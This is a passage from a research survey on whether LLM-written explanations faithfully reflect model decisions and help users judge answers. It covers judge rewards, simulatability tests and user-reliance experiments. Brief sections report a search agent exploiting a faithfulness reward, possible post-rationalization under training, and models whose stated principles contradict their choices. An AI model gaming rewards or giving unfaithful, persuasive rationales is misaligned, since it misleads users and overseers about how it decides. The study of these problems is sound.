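The reward combines the share of "yes" verdicts with automatic checks of the format, the answer and the choice of documents. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several documents, a seven-billion-parameter model went from 35.8 to 53.1 per cent correct answers. The share of traces that the judge found consistent overall rose from 58.5 to 83.9 per cent.

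Most of that improvement came without the judge. When Liu and colleagues removed the judge's reward and changed nothing else, the share of consistent traces still reached 82.0 per cent. Across all the settings they compared, the reward added about two points.

The judge seems fairly good at its task. On 500 traces from MuSiQue, it agreed with human annotators on 93 per cent of the individual checks. It can catch an invented claim, a citation from outside the list or a conclusion that does not follow, but it cannot establish what caused the answer. Liu and colleagues say that their score describes the written trace and not the model's hidden computation.

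In the honey case, a model might have learned the twelve-month limit in training, before reading any of the passages. It could still plan to look for an age limit, list the health service's page, quote the sentence, conclude "No" and pass all four checks. The judge measures support and consistency, so training a model on its scores could produce more careful post-rationalization as easily as more faithful reasoning, and either would raise the score.

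Xu and colleagues' method has a similar limit. They trained a smaller model to imitate an LLM judge's verdicts and used it to reward a search agent for reasoning from the retrieved text. The agent's average faithfulness score over seven question sets rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and its correct answers rose from 43.1 to 44.7 per cent. When they applied the reward from the first step of training, the faithfulness score reached 0.766 but correct answers reached only 43.3 per cent. They concluded that the agent had learned to exploit the reward. In both projects, the model that supplied the reward also supplied the main faithfulness score, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that particular judge.

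Khan and Bhuyan suggest including an intervention in training. The training program would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again and penalize it if the citation moved. This needs no judge and bases the reward on how the model responds to a changed input. But a model could learn to ignore phrases added to the end of a passage without relying any more on the page it cites. A stricter version would also edit the cited page and reward the model when its answer changed to match. However, a model trained this way would learn to follow its sources even when they are wrong, which may be the worse fault when the question is about feeding a baby.

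## Prediction tests: whether a rationale shows how the model will answer next

Unlike a hint experiment, a prediction test does not require the researcher to know any influence on the answer in advance. If a system says it advises against honey because of the risk of botulism before the first birthday, a parent can expect it to answer "No" when asked whether a six-month-old can have honey and "Yes" for a two-year-old. If it answers differently, the explanation misled the parent about how the system decides.

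### Predicting the answer to a different question

In early versions of the test, readers had to predict the answer being explained. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues objected to scoring explanations by how closely they resemble human ones, because this does not show whether they fit what the model does. Prediction is a better test, but an explanation such as "Honey is unsafe before the first birthday" gives the answer away, so a reader can predict it without learning anything about the model. Researchers call this problem leakage.

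Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoided leakage by asking about questions other than the one explained. They measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question (counterfactuals). For example, if a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. The idea is older, but they were the first to apply it to free-text explanations.

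GPT-4 failed a test of this kind on two questions about Casablanca. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT there, it answered "yes" and explained that people in a Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork. Asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it led readers to expect a second "yes".

Chen and colleagues scored explanations on two measures:

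precision = correct predictions / follow-up questions to which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between those follow-up questions

The explanation "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions. For StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, LLMs wrote ten follow-up questions per explanation, and people used the explanation to predict the model's answers. GPT-4's precision was 83.9 per cent when it explained its answer afterwards and 81.1 per cent when it reasoned first, while GPT-3.5 scored about 77 per cent either way. Reasoning before the answer therefore gave no clear advantage.

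People's explanations were more reliable than GPT-4's. In the published version of the study, Chen and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain their own answers and then answer follow-up questions. The annotators' explanations had a precision of 91.5 per cent, compared with 82.8 per cent for GPT-4's on the same examples. Some of this difference may come from memory, since people who remember an explanation can try to stay consistent with it.

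The study also had people rate how plausible each explanation was, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, where 1 is perfect). The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388, so noise in the ratings does not explain this. In a preference test, a judge who picks the more plausible of two explanations is therefore no more likely to pick the one that better predicts the model's answers.

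### A hummingbird, a pea and a dollar bill

A precision of 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would have done with no explanation. Many follow-up questions have an obvious answer, and on yes-or-no questions readers would be right about half the time by guessing.

The follow-up questions can also test the wrong thing. In one of the worked examples that Chen and colleagues gave the LLMs, a model's rationale is that a bee hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea one gram, so the two would not balance on a scale. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. To predict "yes", a reader has to know that a dollar bill weighs about a gram and assume that the model would use that weight too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that this mostly tests knowledge of the world. A model could compare weights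 as its rationale describes and still answer "no" because it has the wrong weight for the bill.

Chen and colleagues recognized that readers' knowledge may differ from the model's. They told readers to follow the model's stated claims wherever these applied and to use their own knowledge for the rest, because checking the model's knowledge each time would have taken too long. This rule makes readers more consistent with one another, but differences between their knowledge and the model's still count against the explanation.

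### Nearby cases and a baseline

Mayne and colleagues address both problems. They took seven public data sets, six of them tables of people with features such as age, blood pressure or job, and turned each record into a short description followed by a question with two possible answers. One question is whether a man in his forties with a certain kind of chest pain and normal cholesterol has heart disease. The counterfactuals are other records from the same data set that differ in at most two features, so a reader needs to know which features affect the model's answer but needs few outside facts.

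In a prediction test, the model under study, called the reference model, answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, is given the question, the answer and a similar case, and predicts how the reference model will answer that case. It then predicts again, this time with the explanation. Finally, the reference model answers the similar case, and the researchers count how often the predictor was right with and without the explanation.

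If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, then

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanations produce. If accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.82, the gain is 0.07 out of a possible 0.25, which gives a score of 0.28. The same gain from a starting accuracy of 0.50 would score 0.14, because the possible gain is twice as large. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they made predictions less accurate.

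Mayne and colleagues tested 18 reference models on 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with normalized gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The table shows a selection of the results, and its last column gives the share of cases in which the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Misled all five |
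|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The smallest models gave the worst explanations, but beyond that, size made little difference. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest gain. Even with explanations from GPT-5.2, the predictors were wrong about 18 per cent of the time.

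Some of these errors were unavoidable because a model's answers vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models many times to estimate the highest gain a perfect predictor could reach, which was 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35 per cent for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

### A traffic dilemma

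The average gain was lowest, at 6.0 per cent, on Moral Machines, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. On a set of diabetes cases it was 42.8 per cent. Gemma 3 12B's gain on Moral Machines was −30.4 per cent, meaning that predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader of that explanation would expect it to continue straight whoever was in the road, but when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and hit the men.

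The stated principle fits the model's first choice, and only the answer to the second case contradicts it. Each model answered each case once, so a single reversal could be chance. Chance seems less likely because Claude Opus 4.5 also contradicted a similar explanation on the same dilemma.

The other data sets give little support to the idea that models hide their social biases. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

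### What the test would look like for retrieved passages

These results do not transfer directly to question answering. Nearly all the evidence comes from decisions between two options, mostly about cases fully described by a short list of features. A question-answering system reads passages and writes free text, and two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues suggest showing readers the model's real answer among invented ones and asking which is real. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends prediction tests to tasks in which the model writes free text.

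The predictors in the main test were also models, and how much the explanations helped depended on the model. Three weaker predictors gained about 11 or 12 percentage points, and two stronger ones about 5. The stronger predictors had less room to improve, but even their normalized gain, which accounts for this, was smaller, at just under a quarter against roughly a third. Part of the benefit came from reducing false predictions that the decision would change. Without explanations, the weaker predictors made this error in 30 to 39 per cent of the cases where the decision stayed the same, and explanations cut that rate roughly in half.

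In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), explanations helped weak predictors of a model's behaviour but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The researchers searched real user conversations for surprising behaviour by a model, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models on thousands of such findings to explain their own behaviour, which produced the explanations given to the predictors.

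Explanations might help human readers more or less than they help either group. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had both people and LLMs predict a model's answers before and after reading its explanations, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. A reader who can predict a system's next answer may still not know whether to accept its current one.

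For the honey question, a researcher could use the same design but vary the passages as well as the question. Suppose the system answers "No" for a ten-month-old and explains, "The health service's page sets the limit at twelve months, so I followed that." The table compares the answers this explanation implies with those a model would give if it ignored the pages and answered from its training.

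| Change to the case | Answer the explanation implies | Answer from training alone |
|---|---|---|
| The child is fourteen months old | Yes | Yes |
| The search returns only the blog that allows honey from eight months | Yes, or no clear answer | No |
| The child is fourteen months old and the page sets the limit at eighteen months | No | Yes |

The first change cannot detect post-rationalization, because both kinds of model give the same answer. The second and third would reveal it, because a reader who believed the explanation would predict the wrong answer. The second is also more natural, because searches often miss a page, whereas a health service with an eighteen-month limit would have to be invented.

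Predictors would see the question, the answer and both sets of passages, first without a rationale and then with one. Some should instead receive a rationale from another model that gave the same answer, to separate information specific to the system from what anyone could infer. The same design could compare an evidence sentence, an answer-conditioned summary and a self-explanation. It would work best with passages that disagree, because predictors will be nearly perfect without any rationale if all the passages support one answer.

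### Explanations that state what would change the answer

A system could also predict its own answer to an altered question, as in "I would have said yes if the child were over twelve months old." This is called a counterfactual self-explanation, and anyone with access to the system can check it by asking the altered question.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) reports such a check. Ten open models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to change its own answer, and classified the edited version. The researchers used the share of answers that changed, called the flip rate, to measure faithfulness. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

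Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to identify the key reasons for its verdict before editing. Its edits became smaller, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Both changes made the explanations look better, but the edits flipped the verdict less often. The researchers conclude that the prompt gave the explanations a human-looking structure without bringing them closer to what drove the verdict.

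A smaller edit is also less likely to change a verdict, which could account for some of the drop. A high flip rate is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since almost anyone could turn a positive review negative by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful". Still, a researcher who only compared the edits with human annotations would have chosen the less faithful prompt.

### Self-knowledge or a good guess

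Two position papers from 2026 argue that a fluent explanation is not evidence of how a model reached a decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models cannot observe their own processes. They also point out that asking for an explanation can itself change the answer, and that models tend to give reasons that agree with what people already believe. They distrust tests that alter the input, because a comma may be enough to change a model's answer and artificial text may contain patterns that the model can exploit. Mayne and colleagues use real records, which largely meets the objection about artificial text but not the one about sensitivity to small changes.

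Wang's standard for crediting explanations implies a direct test when applied to models' own answers. A model's self-explanation should be more useful for predicting the model's next answers than a reason made up by a narrator after learning the decision.

Mayne and colleagues ran such a comparison by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used only predictors unrelated to either model.

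| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations were more informative than those written by an outside model, even when the outside model was stronger. But the outside models' explanations still produced 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what a predictor learned was available to any capable model that knew the question and the answer.

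Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to privileged self-knowledge, which is information about a model that only that model can obtain. A reasoning model could get some of this information by rereading its own trace, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they do not write such traces.

A simpler explanation is that a model relies on the same learned habits when it decides and when it explains. Suppose training led one model to give a lot of weight to cholesterol, and another to chest pain. Each would tend to use that feature when deciding and to mention it when explaining any decision, including another model's. Each would then explain its own answers more accurately than the other model could, even without any access to how it reached them.

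An outside model can apparently learn such habits from examples. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained one copy of each model on 23,944 examples about its own behaviour, and another copy on the same number about the other model's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the trained copy of the other model did.

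The two results are compatible, since the narrators in the first study were given a single answer, while the outside models in the second were given thousands of examples of the behaviour they predicted. If the advantage consists of habits, it should shrink as an outside model is given more examples of them. But the studies also differ in model size and task, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage might appear with more training data. Results from earlier experiments with planted hints disagree, and one experiment found privileged access in the same two models.

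Both position papers mainly conclude that fluency is not evidence of how a model decided, and the near-zero correlation between plausibility and precision directly supports this. A gain in prediction is not enough evidence either, because explanations from outside models produce most of it. Even if a model cannot observe itself, its explanations may still carry information about it, because the same training shapes its decisions and its explanations. By Wang's standard, models deserve a little credit, because on two-way decisions about mostly tabular cases, their own explanations help predict their next decision slightly better than another model's explanations of the same answer. This advantage is an average, and a reader cannot tell from the text of one explanation whether it is among those that misled every predictor.

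## User experiments: a generated explanation against none

User experiments test usefulness directly. The simplest ones compare an answer that has a generated explanation with the same answer alone. In the two largest, explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. In a smaller one, on logic questions, explanations helped people a great deal, even when the answer was wrong.

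### Measuring reliance

Let a be the share of right answers that people accept, b the share of wrong answers that they accept, and p the share of the system's answers that are right. If people can only accept or reject each answer, then

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

The difference a − b measures discrimination, which is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. A high b indicates overreliance. The following numbers are invented.

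| | Answer alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Right answers accepted (a) | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted (b) | 40% | 60% |
| Discrimination (a − b) | 20 points | 20 points |
| Accuracy if half of the answers are right | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy if 90 per cent of the answers are right | 60% | 76% |

The explanation makes people trust the system more and agree with it more often, but it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. In the last row, accuracy rises anyway because nearly all the extra answers people accept are right. A notice telling people to accept everything would raise it further, to 90 per cent. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation informed anyone, unless the researchers also report a and b.

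Some studies report the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with b, the share of wrong answers that people accept. If half of the answers in the invented case are right, the first share rises only from 40 to 43 per cent, although people accept 50 per cent more wrong answers. It can even fall while b rises, if people accept enough additional right answers.

When a question has several options, a person who rejects the system's wrong answer may still choose another wrong one. Researchers therefore also measure recovery, the share of the system's wrong answers that people replace with the right one.

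### Factual questions without a search engine

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. (The lead author is not the Kim who developed SuRe.) Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta gave an answer alone or added a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links but had to agree not to search the web, and nobody told them how often Theta was right.

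| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the accuracy rates that Kim and colleagues report for right and wrong answers. All the averages are low because they chose questions that most people guess wrong. Even without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, which left less room for an explanation to increase acceptance of wrong answers.

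Showing an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. In a regression adjusting for differences between people and between questions, an explanation multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.8 (p = 0.002), but there was no reliable difference between its effects on right and wrong answers. The small gain in overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

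Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations raised this rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. Someone comparing systems by these ratings could tell that people like explanations, but not which explanations defend wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, explanations also reduced how often participants wrote a follow-up question, from 65.3 to 27.6 per cent of the time.

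Sources had a different effect, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 10.0 percentage points and raising acceptance of right answers by 6.2, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop for wrong answers, raising acceptance from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent. The effect of sources is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, against 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that difference may arise because people who check sources differ from those who don't.

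Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" and then put Brazil's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3 per cent of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002). Without any explanation they accepted about 73 per cent, averaged over responses with and without sources. So a visible contradiction removed the extra overreliance that explanations caused, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers. The contradictions arose by chance, and the three questions where they occurred may differ from the other nine in other ways.

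### Exam problems that people could not check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

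The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of that trace instead. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which a second model had to argue that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect. SuRe's users, by contrast, see only the winning summary.

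In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and say that only two-sided explanations improved discrimination. They add in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure it was highest in the group with no explanation.

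| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |

The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix, because those in its main tables differ by up to 1.3 percentage points and aren't quite consistent with the acceptance rates. In both sets of figures, accuracy is about 60.4 per cent with either traces or two-sided explanations.

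Acceptance of wrong answers also follows from the false-trust figures. Half of the answers were wrong, so

b = (share of all answers accepted) × (false trust) / 0.5

The group with no explanation accepted 57.3 per cent of all answers, so it accepted 0.573 × 0.473 / 0.5, or 54.2 per cent, of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives 57.9 per cent for one-sided explanations and 46.9 per cent for two-sided ones, which matches the table apart from rounding. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points and of right answers by almost fourteen. Traces did not change acceptance of wrong answers but raised acceptance of right ones by nearly fifteen points. By these figures, every kind of explanation helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, and traces helped as much as two-sided explanations did. Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in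 the answer-only group to its members' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same kind of members.

The differences are small for groups of this size. Every regression in the paper compares the other groups with the two-sided group, so none tests traces or one-sided explanations against no explanation. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). With no explanation they were 1.39 times as high, which could easily be chance (p = 0.156). Accuracy was also lower with no explanation than with a two-sided one in the regression (p = 0.032), but the 95 per cent interval for the raw difference of 7.3 points runs from −2.6 to 17.0. A p-value of 0.03 is also weak evidence when the paper makes 15 comparisons.

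The comparison between traces and no explanation, which the introduction claims to make, is even less certain. A rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way on the difference in wrong answers accepted. Traces could have caused considerable overreliance, or prevented some, without this experiment detecting it.

The best-supported conclusion is therefore that two-sided explanations cause less overreliance than one-sided ones. They may need little information to do this. In the published example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that R1 made any of them. Such a list may work mainly by reminding people that the answer could be wrong. But people with two-sided explanations accepted the same share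 of answers overall as people with no explanation (57.3 per cent), so they did not simply become more suspicious of every answer.

Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes least often for R1's own traces, which came from the system's actual run (56.5 per cent), and 83.0 per cent of the time for the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after seeing R1's answer. Participants accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they did not. They were right more often when they did not find it helpful (66.7 per cent of the time, against 55.8 per cent), perhaps because R1's traces were harder to follow on problems that it got wrong.

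### Logic questions on which explanations helped

The clearest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers split 80 science and engineering students into four groups of 20 and gave them ten questions about the logic of short arguments, taken from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, of which six were right and four were wrong.

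| What students saw | Right AI answers followed | Recovery from wrong AI answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the model's probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanation accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than students who saw only the answer. They were right more often than the model, which was right 60 per cent of the time. Students who saw only the answers were right less often than the model, so they would have scored higher by accepting all of them. The explanation raised accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone, a statistically significant gain (p < 0.001). The evidence on recovery, the correction of wrong answers, is harder to assess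 because the paper prints the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, probably by mistake. The reported percentages correspond to 38 corrections out of 80 with the explanation and 22 out of 80 without it.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on their other task, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and chooses the missing panel. The AI was again right on six items out of ten. Students working alone were right 24.6 per cent of the time, and those with AI help between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences among the kinds of help. Students who read the model's explanation followed 84.2 per cent of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2 per cent of its wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group with AI help. This last figure needs some caution because the groups saw different puzzles with answers from different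 models.

A separate experiment avoids that problem by following the same people through each step. Twenty-seven students solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their choice after each. The explanation was either a paragraph of text or a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the model.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
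|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but they became more confident only when they then saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. On puzzles the AI got wrong, they were right a third of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

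### Flawed reasons and confident wording

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave every participant a rationale and varied its quality and tone, whereas the experiments so far compare an explanation with none. Each of the 68 participants checked six factual claims and saw an LLM's answer and step-by-step reasoning for each. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate error. Some rationales ended with a statement of confidence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with an expression of doubt, and some with neither.

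People adopted the answer 94 per cent of the time when the rationale was correct and 86 per cent when it was incorrect. They adopted it 96 per cent of the time when the rationale ended with a sentence expressing confidence, 84 per cent when that sentence expressed doubt, and 91 per cent when there was no such sentence. Changing only the closing sentence therefore affected adoption at least as much as an error in the reasoning did.

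In the published example, the answer is right even when the rationale is wrong. The question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer is "No" in both versions. The incorrect rationale places Miami in California, then notes that it lies on the Atlantic and concludes that it is not on the West Coast. If the other questions follow this pattern, people who reacted to the bad reasoning judged the rationale well but rejected a right answer, so the drop from 94 to 86 per cent would not show them catching wrong answers.

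The participants' comments suggest that many checked the rationales for errors. Several wrote that they went through the steps to see where an answer might have gone wrong, and that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary. Yet most adopted the answer anyway, perhaps because they already knew where Miami is. Sun and colleagues write that incorrect rationales lowered trust more than showing no rationale did, but their study had no group without a rationale. The closest was a group that had to press a button to see the rationale, and they adopted the answer about as often as people who saw it immediately (88 against 89 per cent).

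### Why the results disagree

Explanations helped people correct wrong answers on the LSAT but not on factual questions or visual puzzles. The experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain this.

The formula shows that accuracy depends heavily on the share of wrong answers. Suppose participants in the study by Palod and colleagues had kept the same acceptance rates but used a system that was right 90 per cent of the time.

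| What people saw | Accuracy, half of the answers right | Accuracy, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.1% | 58.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 70.8% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 66.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.5% | 72.1% |

The one-sided explanation now does better than the two-sided one, although people still accept more wrong answers with it. This result would be a poor reason to prefer it for questions about feeding a baby, because accepting one dangerous answer can do far more harm than doubting several good ones. People who rarely see an error may also become less careful, so the real acceptance rates would probably change.

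However, the error rate cannot explain the disagreement. The AI was wrong on 40% of both the LSAT questions and the visual puzzles, yet the explanations had very different effects on the two tasks. Recovery is also measured only on the AI's wrong answers, so having more or fewer of them does not directly change it.

Sample size explains a little more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly seven cases out of ten, and three-quarters of them also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but people who saw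 them followed the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. The two largest experiments, this one and that of Kim and colleagues, therefore agree.

Finding no change in accuracy is only weak evidence that explanations had no effect. If explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong predictions by five percentage points, and seven predictions in ten were right, accuracy would rise by only two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

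The LSAT result is also unlikely to be due to chance, at least for accuracy, even with only 20 people in a group. The small number of questions is a more serious limit. Everyone answered the same ten, so the finding on recovery depends on four wrong answers and what ChatGPT-5 wrote about them. Testing more students would make the result more precise for those four questions but would not show whether it holds for others.

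A third possible cause is that readers can check the reasoning in some tasks but not in others. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. This fits the LSAT, where the argument is on the page and a student can compare each claim in the explanation with it. It also fits the factual questions, because readers can't confirm a fact such as the population of Brazil by reasoning alone.

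The visual puzzles fit less well, because everything needed to solve them was on the screen too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers struggle to match a verbal description to a pattern of shapes. That is plausible, but the two tasks also used different models and styles of explanation.

In a study by Zhu and colleagues, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so the justifications had no clear effect. The same justifications raised the accuracy of LLM judges that gave an immediate verdict from 55.0 to 84.8 per cent. An explanation may therefore help most when readers can follow it but would not have found the argument themselves.

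The results on the exam problems partly contradict this account. On problems that participants said they could not solve, accuracy was 46.7 per cent with the answer alone and 58.9 per cent with a reasoning trace, so traces seemed to help even people who could hardly have checked them. On problems whose solution participants said they knew at once, accuracy was 80.0 per cent with the answer alone and 63.6 per cent with a trace. But these subgroups are small and based on participants' own reports.

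The remaining cause, which has the most support, is whether the explanation of a wrong answer reveals that something is wrong. When Theta's explanation contradicted itself, acceptance of the wrong answer fell by almost 14 points. The format of the text can also affect how easily people find an error. Lim and colleagues had 50 people look for errors planted in GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, logic and factual questions, in six formats. Participants found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1 per cent of the time when the reasoning began with a plan and then followed it. They also raised more false alarms in the planned format (19.2 against 7.7 per cent), although slightly more of them preferred it overall. Each format received at most 50 judgments, some on correct reasoning, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

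For the LSAT explanations, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on how each option related to the argument. This would help expose errors, because when the model chose wrongly, the student could also read its comment on the right option and might find that option the better fit. The explanations for Theta's wrong answers, by contrast, came from a prompt to explain why the wrong answer was correct, and the one-sided explanations of exam problems came from a similar prompt.

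This could also explain why two-sided explanations led to less overreliance than one-sided ones, and why those students' classmates did so badly on the puzzles, where the prompt asked the model to explain only its best choice. But none of the experiments isolates this feature. A direct test would use many more LSAT questions and give one group comments on every option and another group an equally long defence of the chosen one. If the second group recovered from fewer wrong answers, the benefit came from seeing the alternatives, and we shouldn't expect a fluent argument for a single answer to provide it.

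## User experiments: source passages against generated explanations

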